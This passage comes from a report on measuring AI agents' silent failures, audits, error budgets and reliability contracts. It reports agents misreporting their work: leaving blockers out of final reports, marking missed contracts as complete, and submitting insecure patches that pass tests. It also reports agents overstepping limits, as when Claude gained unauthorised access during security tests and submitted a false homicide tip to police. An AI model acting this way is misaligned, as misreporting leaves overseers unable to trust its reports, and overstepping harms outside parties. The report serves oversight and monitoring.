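Nothing in such a response looks wrong, so the check has to send more requests. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 kettles, 30 of them red. The count of red kettles plus the count of kettles that aren't red should equal the count of all kettles:

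$$N(\text{red}) + N(\text{not red}) = N(\text{all})$$

A working API returns 30 and 90 for the two color groups and 120 for all kettles. An API that ignores the color returns 120 each time, and the check catches this because the two groups add up to 240 instead of 120. The check misses any fault that keeps the sum correct. For example, if the API also counts "reduced" kettles as red, the two groups still add up to 120.

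Dip and colleagues gave agents counting tasks on an API with deliberate faults and compared different ways for the software to respond to a failed check. The table gives the share of runs with a wrong answer. The first column of results averages seven models with downloadable weights.

| Response to a suspect count | Seven open models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
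| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warn, and allow the answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

With an earlier version of the check, the open models reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs where they had received a warning. A prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but their share still ranged from 0% to 59% across those seven models. Urging caution without a failed check as evidence barely helped, and 73.3% of answers were wrong. The agents needed both evidence of the problem and the option of not giving a number.

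Some of these answers were only partly silent. After a warning, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. A researcher who reads the full answer will know to be careful, but the problem will not show in a spreadsheet that stores only the numerical result. A team therefore has to decide whether to judge silence by the full answer or by the stored result.

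Withholding the count mostly replaced wrong answers with "cannot be determined", which made up 95.8% of the open models' answers on faulty tasks. Their correct answers on those tasks fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The method therefore lowers the silent failure rate without raising the completion rate. On tasks without a fault, 84.9% of answers were correct with or without the method. On six new kinds of fault, written after the method was final, the share of wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because the check couldn't detect some of them.

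Prevention can do better when the cause is a wrong filter name. On nine real APIs, with one mistake planted in the documentation, agents gave wrong counts in 89.8% of runs. When the software rejected any request with an undocumented parameter, wrong counts fell to 21.0% and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the agent got an error message and could fix its request.

### Code that passes its tests

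*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent failure in software work as code that runs and passes the available functional tests but has a security flaw. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent says about its work, because passing the tests is enough to mislead the developer. Such a run, like one that succeeds by a forbidden route, counts as completed until somebody adds a requirement that rules it out.

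Researchers gave 150 security-related tasks to seven kinds of agent software, all using GPT-4o-mini, and got 1,030 usable runs. An automatic security scan and a risk score flagged 252 patches that had passed the tests. After reading the code, the researchers confirmed 170 of these as silent failures. In one, the task was to fix code that passed a user's input to the command line. The agent limited the input's length but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed every test because the tests used only harmless inputs.

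| Type of flaw | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Agent left out a necessary protection | 82 |
| Agent added a new vulnerability | 52 |
| Agent added a protection that was too weak | 36 |

Dividing 170 by 1,030 gives 16.5%, but this isn't a general rate for coding agents. Every task concerned security, and the researchers chose many of the later tasks to find more examples of particular flaws. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model. The rate could also be too low, because the researchers read only the code that automatic tools had flagged and didn't count any flaws those tools missed.

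Some of the agent teams included a reviewer, but Bai and colleagues report that these reviewers failed to stop the flaws in the confirmed cases. Those cases contain only flaws that remained at the end. If a reviewer had caught nine flaws out of ten, the nine would not appear in the data, so we can't tell from this study how much a reviewer helps.

### Runs that stop without a report

A run that stops without recording a status can be harder to notice than a false claim of success, because there is no claim to check. On AppWorld, 3,120 of the 8,190 runs (38%) ended this way. The share depended heavily on the agent software, at 53% for a design that plans all its steps in advance and 19% for one that makes structured function calls. Advani excludes these runs from false success, which is correct for that measure, but a team that tracks only false success would miss them.

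Whether a stopped run is silent depends on whether somebody is waiting for its result. A customer in a chat notices within a minute or two that the agent has stopped replying. But if a shop's agent stops halfway through preparing supplier orders at two in the morning, the first sign may be an empty shelf a week later. A stopped program can't send its own alarm, so a separate program has to compare the runs that started with the runs that finished and alert somebody when a result is late. A simple measure is the share of started runs with no final status by a stated deadline, which can be calculated without knowing the correct results.

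### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent's final report can also contain no false statements but leave out a problem that stopped part of the work. Suppose the shop asks its agent to summarise complaints from all four regions, and the file for one region is missing. The agent summarises the other three and doesn't mention the gap. A search of the report for words such as "successfully" may find nothing, but the manager will still believe the summary is complete.

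OpenAI tests whether its models fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models left out such obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests, though they did about as well on most other alignment tests. A newer and more capable model can therefore be worse at reporting its own problems. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the subject in a section called "Blocker Deception".

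*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a news report that Astra is "twice as likely to hide coding failures", and notes that the headline doesn't give the point of comparison. A doubling also means little without the underlying rate. A rise from 1% to 2% would add 10 omissions per 1,000 blocked tasks, while a rise from 20% to 40% would add 200.

The denominator of the silent failure rate should be the number of runs in which something blocked the work, because in other runs the agent has no obstacle to report. The team deploying the agent can create such runs by removing a file or disabling a tool in a test, then counting how many final reports mention the problem.

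## Estimating silent failures in live use, where no answer key exists

In a test, a team can remove a file and know what an honest report should mention. Live requests come with no record of the correct result, so a company can count only the failures that somebody notices. Its reported failure rate therefore depends on how often the agent fails and how often someone notices. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 runs a month, and known failures drop from 300 in January to 200 in June. The table shows January and three possible explanations for June.

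| | Actual failures | Share noticed | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 400 | 75% | 300 |
| June, better agent | 267 | 75% | 200 |
| June, worse detection | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| June, worse agent and much worse detection | 800 | 25% | 200 |

The reported rate falls from 3% to 2% in every case, even though the agent in the last row fails twice as often as before.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged runs

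The shop can estimate the failures it hasn't noticed by having people check random samples of runs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record what the agent claims at the end of each run, such as "$38 refunded to the card for the kettle".
2. Compare the claim with the database wherever possible. A program can confirm that the refund exists without knowing whether the customer was entitled to it.
3. Flag suspicious runs. These include runs that fail the comparison, runs where a tool returned an error before the agent claimed success, and runs that a text classifier scores as likely false successes.
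4. Have people check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged runs against the full records.

An LLM judge is a poor substitute for the people in step 4, since most models in CoworkerBench missed over half the failed runs when they graded without the task's checks.

Suppose the agent reports 10,000 runs as done and the shop flags 600 of them. Reviewers check 200 flagged runs and find 100 failures. They also check 400 of the 9,400 unflagged runs and find 4. The estimated number of failures is

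$$600 \times \frac{100}{200} + 9{,}400 \times \frac{4}{400} = 300 + 94 = 394$$

or 3.9% of the runs reported as done. The flagged runs alone would give 3.0% and miss almost a quarter of the failures.

Another way to get 394 is to weight each failure found by the inverse of the chance that reviewers would pick its run. They checked one flagged run in three, so each failure they found there counts as three. They checked one unflagged run in 23.5, so each failure there counts as 23.5. This works for any number of groups, as long as every run has a known chance of selection above zero. It doesn't work if reviewers choose the runs that look interesting.

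Each unflagged failure changes the estimate a lot, so a second reviewer should confirm it. If one of the four is actually a correct refund, the estimate drops to about 370. Reviewers also shouldn't see which runs the shop flagged. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed an LLM judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

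### How precise the estimate is

Four failures in 400 runs is a small count, so the exact 95% interval is wide, from 0.27% to 2.5%. Across 9,400 unflagged runs, that is 26 to 239 failures. The range for the flagged group is much narrower, at 257 to 343. Combining the two margins (as the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a total of roughly 310 to 550 failures, or 3.1% to 5.5%.

Even if reviewers had found no failures in the 400 unflagged runs, there could still be about 70 among the 9,400, by the rule of three. If only 0.1% of unflagged runs failed, reviewers would have to check about 4,000 to find four.

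Flagging still saves a lot of work, because a plain random sample of all 10,000 runs would have to include about 1,430 to be as precise as these 600. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a rule for dividing the audits: audit most heavily where the result is hardest to predict, but give every run a minimum chance of being audited. For the shop, the rule gives about 146 flagged and 454 unflagged runs. That would reduce the standard error only from 51 failures to 50, so the exact split hardly matters here.

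Stopping an audit as soon as the result looks clear can make an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. The shop can avoid this problem by fixing the sample size in advance. It can also use a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that remains valid however often someone checks it. In the simulation, the confidence sequence contained the true rate at every check in 99.5% of the audits. It is only guaranteed to remain valid if the agent stays the same during the audit.

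### Correcting the flagged rate

Audits cost money every month, so a team may want to run one audit and then rely on the flags. Two error rates make this possible. The detector's sensitivity is the share of failed runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good runs that it leaves alone. The correction is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

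The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

According to the shop's audit, the detector flagged 300 of 394 failures (76% sensitivity) and did not flag 9,306 of 9,606 good runs (96.9% specificity). With 6% of runs flagged, the formula gives a failure rate of 3.9%, which necessarily matches the audit's failure rate because both error rates come from that audit. The formula becomes useful the following month, when the shop has a new flagged rate but no new audit.

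The result depends heavily on specificity when failures are rare. The next table keeps the flagged rate at 6% and the sensitivity at 76%.

| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 98% | 5.4% |
| 97% | 4.1% |
| 96% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 1.4% |
| 94% | 0% |
| 93% | −1.4% |

At a specificity of 94%, false alarms alone would account for all the flags. Below that, the formula gives a negative number of failures. Few teams know their detector's specificity to within a percentage point. If reviewers check 300 good runs and find that the detector flagged nine, the specificity could be anywhere from 94.4% to 98.6%, and the corrected failure rate from about 0.5% to 6%.

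*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* based one specificity estimate on only three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used a detector with a specificity of 96.8% and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the raw rate was below 3.2%. A zero under that rule means only that the detector can't measure a rate so low.

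Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both error rates. Their variance formula multiplies the sensitivity term by the square of the failure rate and the specificity term by the square of the success rate. At a failure rate of 3.9%, the second multiplier is about 600 times the first. A team with rare failures should therefore use most of its labels on good runs, to estimate the detector's false alarm rate more precisely.

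### When the detector's accuracy drifts

More labels don't help if the detector's error rates have changed since people measured them. Suppose the shop's agent gets a new model that words its messages differently, and the detector's sensitivity falls from 76% to 50%. The agent still fails in 394 of 10,000 runs, but the detector now flags about 497 runs instead of 600. Using the old error rates, the shop would estimate a failure rate of 2.5% and report that silent failures had dropped by more than a third, even though the actual rate hadn't changed.

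Classifiers can lose accuracy on runs by models newer than those in their training data. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a classifier trained on runs by 2024 models reached an AUROC of 0.73 on runs by newer models, about 0.1 lower than classifiers trained on the newer runs.

Lee and colleagues argue that their correction stays unbiased when the test data differ from the labelled data. This holds if the judge's errors depend only on whether a run is good or bad. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and Ameur and colleagues both argue that this condition can't be assumed. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. The analysis doesn't establish that length caused the difference. Still, a shop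 whose requests became longer could see many more flags even if no more runs failed.

A mismatch in the error rates does the most damage when the detector is weak, because the correction divides the mismatch by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the shop's case this value is 0.73, which makes errors about 1.4 times as large. Fiedler simulated a comparison of two models using a judge with a value of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a worse comparison than using the raw scores.

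Ameur and colleagues also simulated four agents and applied the correction using the exact average error rates from the labelled runs. The corrected estimates were still wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random audits of each agent kept the average error below 0.3 percentage points. The simulations were designed to expose the problem, so the error in real use could be much smaller. But the result favours small monthly audits over one large annual audit, and a new audit whenever the model, the software or the mix of requests changes.

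### Complaints, reversals and planted failures

Companies already have other evidence of failed runs, and most of it costs less than an audit.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | A promised refund that never arrived | Customers who don't notice, give up, or received too much |
| Reopened cases | A repair that didn't fix the problem | Customers who open a new case or shop elsewhere |
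| Reversed transactions | A wrong refund that staff later cancelled | Actions that never happened, since there is nothing to reverse |
| Reconciliation of records | A refund in the shop's database with no matching bank payment | A refund for the wrong item, which matches in both |
| Planted test cases | Whether the shop notices a failure it created on purpose | Kinds of failure nobody thought to plant |

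Complaints and reopened cases also include runs that didn't fail, such as those where a customer disliked a correct refusal. None of these signals gives a failure rate on its own, but a sudden change in any of them is a good reason to audit the runs involved.

Measuring the detector against customer complaints would overstate its sensitivity, because failures that customers notice probably leave clearer traces than those they don't. If 60 customers complained about real failures and the detector had flagged 54 of those runs, its sensitivity would appear to be 90%, whereas the audit estimate was 76%.

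Planted cases avoid that problem because the shop chooses the failures. If staff create 50 failed runs in a copy of the system and the detector flags 40, its sensitivity to those kinds of failure is 80%, with an interval from 66% to 90%. Planted cases are also the only practical option for very rare events. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered only after staff found the missing transcripts in August.

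Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing similar or worse. Finding all four is encouraging, but it supports a sensitivity of only about 47% or more, and Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the scan. A random audit of the 472 million unflagged transcripts would add little, because even 10,000 clean ones would be consistent with more than 140,000 missed incidents. Planting a few hundred varied incidents would test the scan far better.

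### One production system over eight weeks

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 silent failures from April to early June in a personal assistant in real use. In each incident, something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and sends the results to its owner by chat. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which look for broken rules across the whole system.

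In one of them, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake saved the error messages where the next step expected research notes. The language model read the messages and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent out as a routine digest. In another, a new daily job passed its tests but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule. Wu's remedy for that kind of failure is reconciliation, in which a program compares the list of jobs that should exist with the jobs actually scheduled.

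People reading the output found roughly 70% of the silent failures. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading what the system sends, and reports that this still finds more failures than the automatic checks do. One planted fault failed to trigger a new check, which led Wu to discover that 67 existing checks had contained no working code for months and had passed every time.

Wu also reviewed how the governance checks had performed in the first 15 incidents. They had prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, they missed the problem because nobody had thought to check for anything like it. Checks added afterwards at least partly blocked the same kind of failure from recurring in 13 cases (87%).

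The 0% is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems, because the study included only incidents in which the automatic indicators had stayed normal. This excluded any failure the checks prevented, so the figure can't show how many they stopped. The 87% is better evidence that checks written after a failure are useful, though it depends on the judgement of Wu and Claude, who run the system and wrote the new checks.

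Wu's study of one system shows how failures can last for weeks even while thousands of tests pass, but it can't show how common such failures are elsewhere. Wu doesn't claim that the frequencies generalise, and accepts that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner. In a shop where customers see only their own refunds, nobody reads all the output.

### Detection delay

The incidents in Wu's study went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest, the operating system had blocked a backup. The tools used to investigate were also blocked, and Wu's software recorded their empty output as normal. Wu found that noticing a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it, and proposes reporting percentiles of the time taken to notice.

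Detection delay is the time from a failure until someone responsible for the agent learns of it. Reporting delay, the time until the affected people are told, should be measured separately. A false police tip shows the difference. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out "anything destructive" but not submitting forms.

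| Event | Date | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submits the tip | July 18 | 0 |
| Anthropic finds it in its test logs | September 28 | 72 |
| Anthropic notifies the police | October 7 | 81 |

*Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026) gives the September date, and *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) gives the October date. The police described a two-month delay and called it "unacceptable". Almost all of the delay was in detecting the incident, so better monitoring would have helped far more than faster reporting. The logs contained the evidence from the first day, and a rule that flagged every form sent to an outside website might have found it within hours.

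The police couldn't have reported the failure, because their website had marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them. The spam filter kept a false lead from investigators, but it also hid the failure from the people most likely to notice it.

Percentiles of detection delay can mislead in the same way as percentiles of completion time, because failures that nobody has found have no delay to record. For example, if complaints, reversals and reconciliation eventually reveal 160 of the shop's estimated 394 silent failures, the percentiles leave out the other 234 or so.

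| Days after the run | Failures found | Share of the 160 found | Share of the estimated 394 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25% | 10% |
| 7 | 90 | 56% | 23% |
| 30 | 130 | 81% | 33% |
| 90 | 160 | 100% | 41% |

The shop's median delay is less than a week for the failures it found. The median for all failures still can't be calculated after 90 days, because the shop has found fewer than half of them. The last column can be calculated only with the audit.

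The delay also distorts comparisons between months. A shop that looks at its records in early July has had five months to discover January's failures and only a few days to discover those from late June, so June will look better even if nothing has changed. The comparison is fair if it includes only failures found within the same number of days after each run, such as 30.

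## Reporting the figures and setting targets

Two months' figures are also comparable only if both reports use the same definitions, and a fixed one-page form is the easiest way to ensure that. The example below covers four weeks of runs by an invented refund agent. The agent reports a run as done when it says it has made the refund, refused it under the rules, or handed it to staff because the rules require that.

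| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 3.1, agent software 4.2, refund rules of September 1; no changes during the period |
| Dates | Runs from September 28 to October 25, 2026; audit from November 2 to 6 |
| Runs started | 12,000 |
| Runs reported as done | 10,000 (83%) |
| Other runs | 1,300 needless handoffs, 400 timeouts, 200 where the customer left, 100 with no final status |
| False successes | About 394 (310 to 550), from an audit of 600 runs |
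| Completion rate | 80% of started runs (79% to 81%) |
| Silent failure rate | 3.3% of started runs (2.6% to 4.6%), or 3.9% of runs reported as done |
| Tail completion rate | 62% (48% to 74%) for gift-card refunds, the lowest of 20 request types |
| pass^8 | 58% (49% to 67%), from 100 test tasks with ten runs each; 81% on a single run |
| Loop rate | 12% of started runs; same call and result as an earlier step, job-status checks exempt |
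| Refunds to the wrong person | None in 12,000 runs (below 0.025%) |

The completion rate is 83% according to the agent's own reports. Subtracting the 394 false successes leaves 9,606 completed runs, or 80%. The shop's database shows no finished refund for any of the other 2,000 runs, so they count as failures.

The 600 audited runs are too few to estimate a rate for each of the 20 request types, so the tail completion rate comes from tests. Gift-card refunds did worst in the first test, which may have been partly bad luck. The shop therefore ran 50 new gift-card requests, of which 31 succeeded, and reported only that result. The loop rate has no interval because a program checked every run.

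*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer form for banks, and two of its items are worth copying. One records the source of each entry, which can be a measurement, the software's settings, a company document or a named person's word. The other lists the changes that would invalidate the results, such as a new model, a new tool or wider access to data. In the paper's examples, a profile lasts one month or until the first such change.

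### Targets and error budgets

A service level objective (SLO) is a numerical target for a service over a stated period. The error budget is the number of failures it allows. For a 99% target and 12,000 runs, that is

$$(1 - 0.99) \times 12{,}000 = 120$$

The refund agent had 2,394 failures, about 20 times that budget. A team that set this target today would miss it every month and soon ignore it. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter in its handbook on running reliable services, suggests setting a first target by rounding current performance down, then improving on it. The shop could start with a target of 80% and track 99% as an aspiration that triggers no action when missed.

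Google also advises against a target of 100%. Some part of any large system will eventually fail, and a team with no room for failure can never risk an update. To be useful, an error budget needs a written agreement on what happens when it runs out. For example, the team might agree to stop releasing new features and work only on reliability.

A team should track its burn rate so that it can act before the budget is gone. The burn rate is how fast a service is using its budget, divided by the rate that would use it up exactly at the end of the period. If the shop has a budget of 120 failures and has 60 in the first of four weeks, its burn rate is 2, and at that rate the budget will run out after two weeks. AWS recommends automatic alarms on the burn rate, and checks that block a new release if it misses its targets in tests.

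Error budgets work less well for agents than for websites, because a website's failures mostly appear in its logs, while the shop has to estimate its agent's silent failures from an audit. Each failure the audit finds among the unflagged runs counts as 23.5 failures, about a fifth of a budget of 120. An agent whose true completion rate is exactly 99% would also exceed 120 failures by chance in nearly half of all periods. To stay within budget 95% of the time, it needs a true rate of about 99.14%, even if its failures are independent.

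### Late replies and wrong refunds

A plain error budget treats a late reply and a wrong refund as equally bad. Suppose the shop has these failures in two periods:

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Late replies | 110 | 60 |
| Wrong refunds | 2 | 30 |
| Total failures | 112 | 90 |
| Total if a wrong refund counts 20 times | 150 | 660 |

Both periods are within a budget of 120, and the second looks better even though the agent made 15 times as many wrong refunds in it. *AI Agent Reliability Engineering in 2026*, a personal blog post, proposes giving costly failures more weight. Doing so corrects the ranking here, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the team can still offset one more wrong refund with 20 fewer late replies.

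Separate budgets prevent that trade. Google recommends different targets for different classes of request, such as 99.99% availability for paying customers and 99.9% for free users. The shop might allow 120 late replies and 12 wrong refunds. An audit of a few hundred runs can't show whether the shop stayed within 12 wrong refunds, because a single failure in the sample of unflagged runs would scale up to almost twice that budget. A program has to compare every refund with the order.

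Some failures, such as sending one customer's money to another, shouldn't have a budget. Hsu and colleagues handle these with floors, pass-or-fail conditions that the team sets before testing. An agent that fails one gets no profile, however good its average. For an agent that helps investigate financial crime, one floor is that its draft reports contain no invented facts.

A floor is compatible with Google's advice against 100% targets. The shop can accept that a payment might someday go to the wrong place and still decide to stop the agent the first time it happens, until somebody has found the cause. But 12,000 runs without a misdirected payment show only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 4,000. Removing the agent's ability to misdirect payments is safer than testing for misuse. For example, the refund tool could be limited to paying the card used for the order.

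Hard limits on spending work the same way. *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overran their budgets. A retry loop that costs a few cents per attempt can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The collection doesn't show how common such incidents are, because it includes only cases where something went wrong.

### Contracts for agents

A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract between a provider and a customer that contains SLOs. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) presents a language for writing such contracts in JSON, a text format that programs can read. It also extends ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software quality, with characteristics such as an agent's autonomy, environmental impact and output consistency. One of its metric types measures drift as the change in an average from one period to the next.

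How well the language works depends on the targets people write in it. Their example contract requires the average time before an agent starts replying to stay below one second over the last ten messages. If nine replies start after 0.2 seconds and the tenth after eight seconds, the average is 0.98 seconds and the agent meets its contract.

Jouneaux and Cabot published software that reads and checks these contracts. They had discussed the quality model with industrial partners but hadn't yet tried the contracts in a formal study. Users can't add their own metrics, and an agent that receives a contract will ignore it because the usual protocol for agent communication doesn't include contracts. A year later, *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) still listed agent contracts as an open problem. According to the paper, a contract should state, besides the usual speed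 and error rates, how much uncertainty is acceptable, how to measure the coverage of checks, and how to cap costs when an agent can retry or delegate.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) tested a narrower kind of contract on a working data service that stores files at several sites. Agents using seven models had to copy a file to a named site or delete it everywhere within 30 seconds. A separate program checked the service every three seconds and decided whether the agent had met the contract.

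In 56 copying runs without an artificial fault, the agents met the contract 33 times and missed it 23 times. The researchers compared simpler ways of deciding whether these runs had succeeded:

| Who or what decides | Misses accepted, of 23 | Successes not accepted, of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 |
| Errors and service health signals | 14 | 1 |
| An LLM judge reading the record | 0 | 20 |
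| One check of the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 |

The judge approved no failed runs, but it also withheld approval from most successful ones, including all 40 successful deletions. A single check of the service worked well for copying but accepted 9 of 16 failed deletions, probably because a file can disappear from one site before the others.

The researchers then let only the separate program mark a run complete, and had it trigger another attempt or a longer wait after a failed check. Of 112 copying runs, half with an artificial delay, the program accepted 109 and ended the other three as unverified. Later checks did not contradict any of the 109 acceptances. For the two models with separate billing, the change added between 5% and 17% to the cost of using the model.

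These results support checking the outcome independently, at least where a program can read it. The later checks looked for the same condition as the original ones, so neither would detect a corrupted file of the right size. The test covered one service and two simple tasks. A report should also separate first attempts from retries. In the copying runs without a delay, 27 of 56 succeeded at the first attempt and all 56 succeeded eventually, so the completion rate is 48% without retries and 100% with them.

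In another comparison, telling the agents the exact contract reduced misses from 23 to 8 of 56, but it did not make their reports more honest. They still reported six of the eight misses as complete.

### Autonomy that depends on the budget

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose that an agent should have more freedom when it has more of its error budget left. They write its autonomy at time t as

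$$a(t) = g\big(B_{\text{remaining}}(t)\big)$$

where g never falls as the remaining budget grows. The shop might let its agent make refunds of up to $100 while at least half the budget remains and up to $25 after that. Once the budget is gone, staff would approve every refund. The budget covers invented actions, broken policies and excess costs as well as ordinary failures.

The idea is attractive because it ties the agent's freedom to evidence and takes effect without a meeting. But unnoticed failures don't use up the budget, so if the shop's detector gets worse, the agent will appear to improve and gain more freedom just when the shop is seeing less of what the agent does. The shop should calculate the remaining budget from audits, and lower the limits when an audit is overdue.

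Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the mechanisms behind their principles in large companies. Their three published studies examine 62 public incidents, 22 software tools and 35 companies' deployments, but none tests whether linking autonomy to a budget reduces failures.

### What companies already use

Error budgets are established practice for ordinary software. Google uses them to run services, and GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* describes assigning one to each category of features. Tools for agents also exist, including AWS's alarms and *Agent SRE*, a software package with error budgets and burn-rate alerts. There is much less evidence that these tools make agents more reliable.

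| Approach | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Error budgets for ordinary software | In regular use, including at Google and GitLab |
| AWS guidance for agents | Tools available; the guidance gives no results |
| AgentSLA | Working software; no formal trial |
| CASE | Authors report using its mechanisms; no test of the budget rule |
| Financial-services profiles | Working draft of September 2026; no pilot |
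| Completion contracts | Tested on one live service with two tasks |

An SLO can't detect a failure that its underlying metric doesn't count. The personal assistant that Wu studied has SLO monitoring and automatic cut-offs, but it still had 22 silent failures that left every indicator normal.

### The dispute over composite scores

A buyer comparing fifteen agents would like a single reliability score. Rabanser and colleagues provide one, but leave safety out of its three-part average. Their own safety formula shows why:

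$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

If an agent does something catastrophic, with a severity of 1, in 1% of runs, its safety score is 0.99. If it scores 0.80 on each of the other three parts, including safety would raise its average to 0.85 despite the catastrophic runs. They therefore treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

CASE gives extra weight to the weakest part. Its index rates how well a company governs its agents in four areas:

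$$M = 0.6 \times \text{lowest score} + 0.4 \times \text{average score}$$

A company with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has an average of 0.68 but an index of 0.27. The index is a good correction when one area is missing entirely, but it wouldn't help with the catastrophic agent, whose highest score is its 0.99 for safety.

Hsu and colleagues keep every performance metric separate and set a minimum for each before the runs. They combine only the levels of evidence behind an agent's profile, which covers its autonomy, the setting it works in, its permitted actions and its controls. The evidence for each can come from documents, the company's own tests or an independent assessor, and the overall level is the lowest among the four areas.

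Each separate minimum a team adds makes it more likely that a good agent will fail one by chance. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing all ten. A team should therefore keep the list short and give each test enough runs. Separate minimums are still better than a composite score for deciding whether to deploy an agent, because a high score for consistency does not make up for paying the wrong customer. A composite is adequate for sorting a long list of candidates, provided the scores that make it up are shown next to it.

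### How to improve a figure without improving the agent

Rabanser and colleagues warn that a team can optimise reliability scores without fixing the failures behind them. A team could do this with any figure on the shop's form, but each has a companion figure that would reveal it.

| Figure | Way to improve it | Companion figure |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | Hand off hard cases and leave them out | Needless handoffs as a share of started runs |
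| Tail completion rate | Merge request types | Number of types, and the rate for each old type |
| pass^8 | Drop the tasks with mixed results | The task list, with reasons for every removal |
| Loop rate | Lower the step limit | Share of runs that reach the limit |
| Silent failure rate | Train the agent to sound less certain | Share of successful runs that the agent clearly reports as done |
| Error budget | Restart it after every update | Failures over a fixed four weeks |

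If the shop leaves its 1,300 needless handoffs out of the calculation, its completion rate rises from 80% to 90%. Leaving out handoffs also rewards the agent for avoiding hard cases, since each one it hands off improves the rate.

Merging types can have an even larger effect. In the earlier example of 20 equally common request types, warranty claims set the tail completion rate at 10%, while most other types were at 97%. If the shop merges the types into five groups of four and keeps warranty claims apart from address changes, the other weak type, the lowest group completes

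$$\frac{10 + 97 + 97 + 97}{4} = 75\%$$

of its requests. A team may have good reasons to regroup its requests, but it should publish the old grouping alongside the new one for at least one period.

A lower step limit cuts off long runs before they can loop. The loop rate falls, but timeouts rise and the same customers go without a refund, as do some who might have got one after a brief loop.

The silent failure rate is the easiest to disguise because it depends on wording. If an agent says "your refund should be on its way" and the refund fails, a strict count of false successes misses the failure because the agent made no firm claim. Such hedging is useful if it appears mainly in failed runs, but the customer learns nothing from it if the agent hedges just as often when the refund exists. The companion figure, the share of successful runs that end with a clear report, detects this because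 it falls when the agent hedges in successful runs.

*AI Agent Reliability Engineering in 2026* recommends restarting the error budget after any important change, since the old target may no longer fit the new agent. But a team that updates its agent every week could keep restarting its budget before it runs out. The team should still count failures over a fixed period, because refunds that failed before an update still affected customers.

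### How high the target should be

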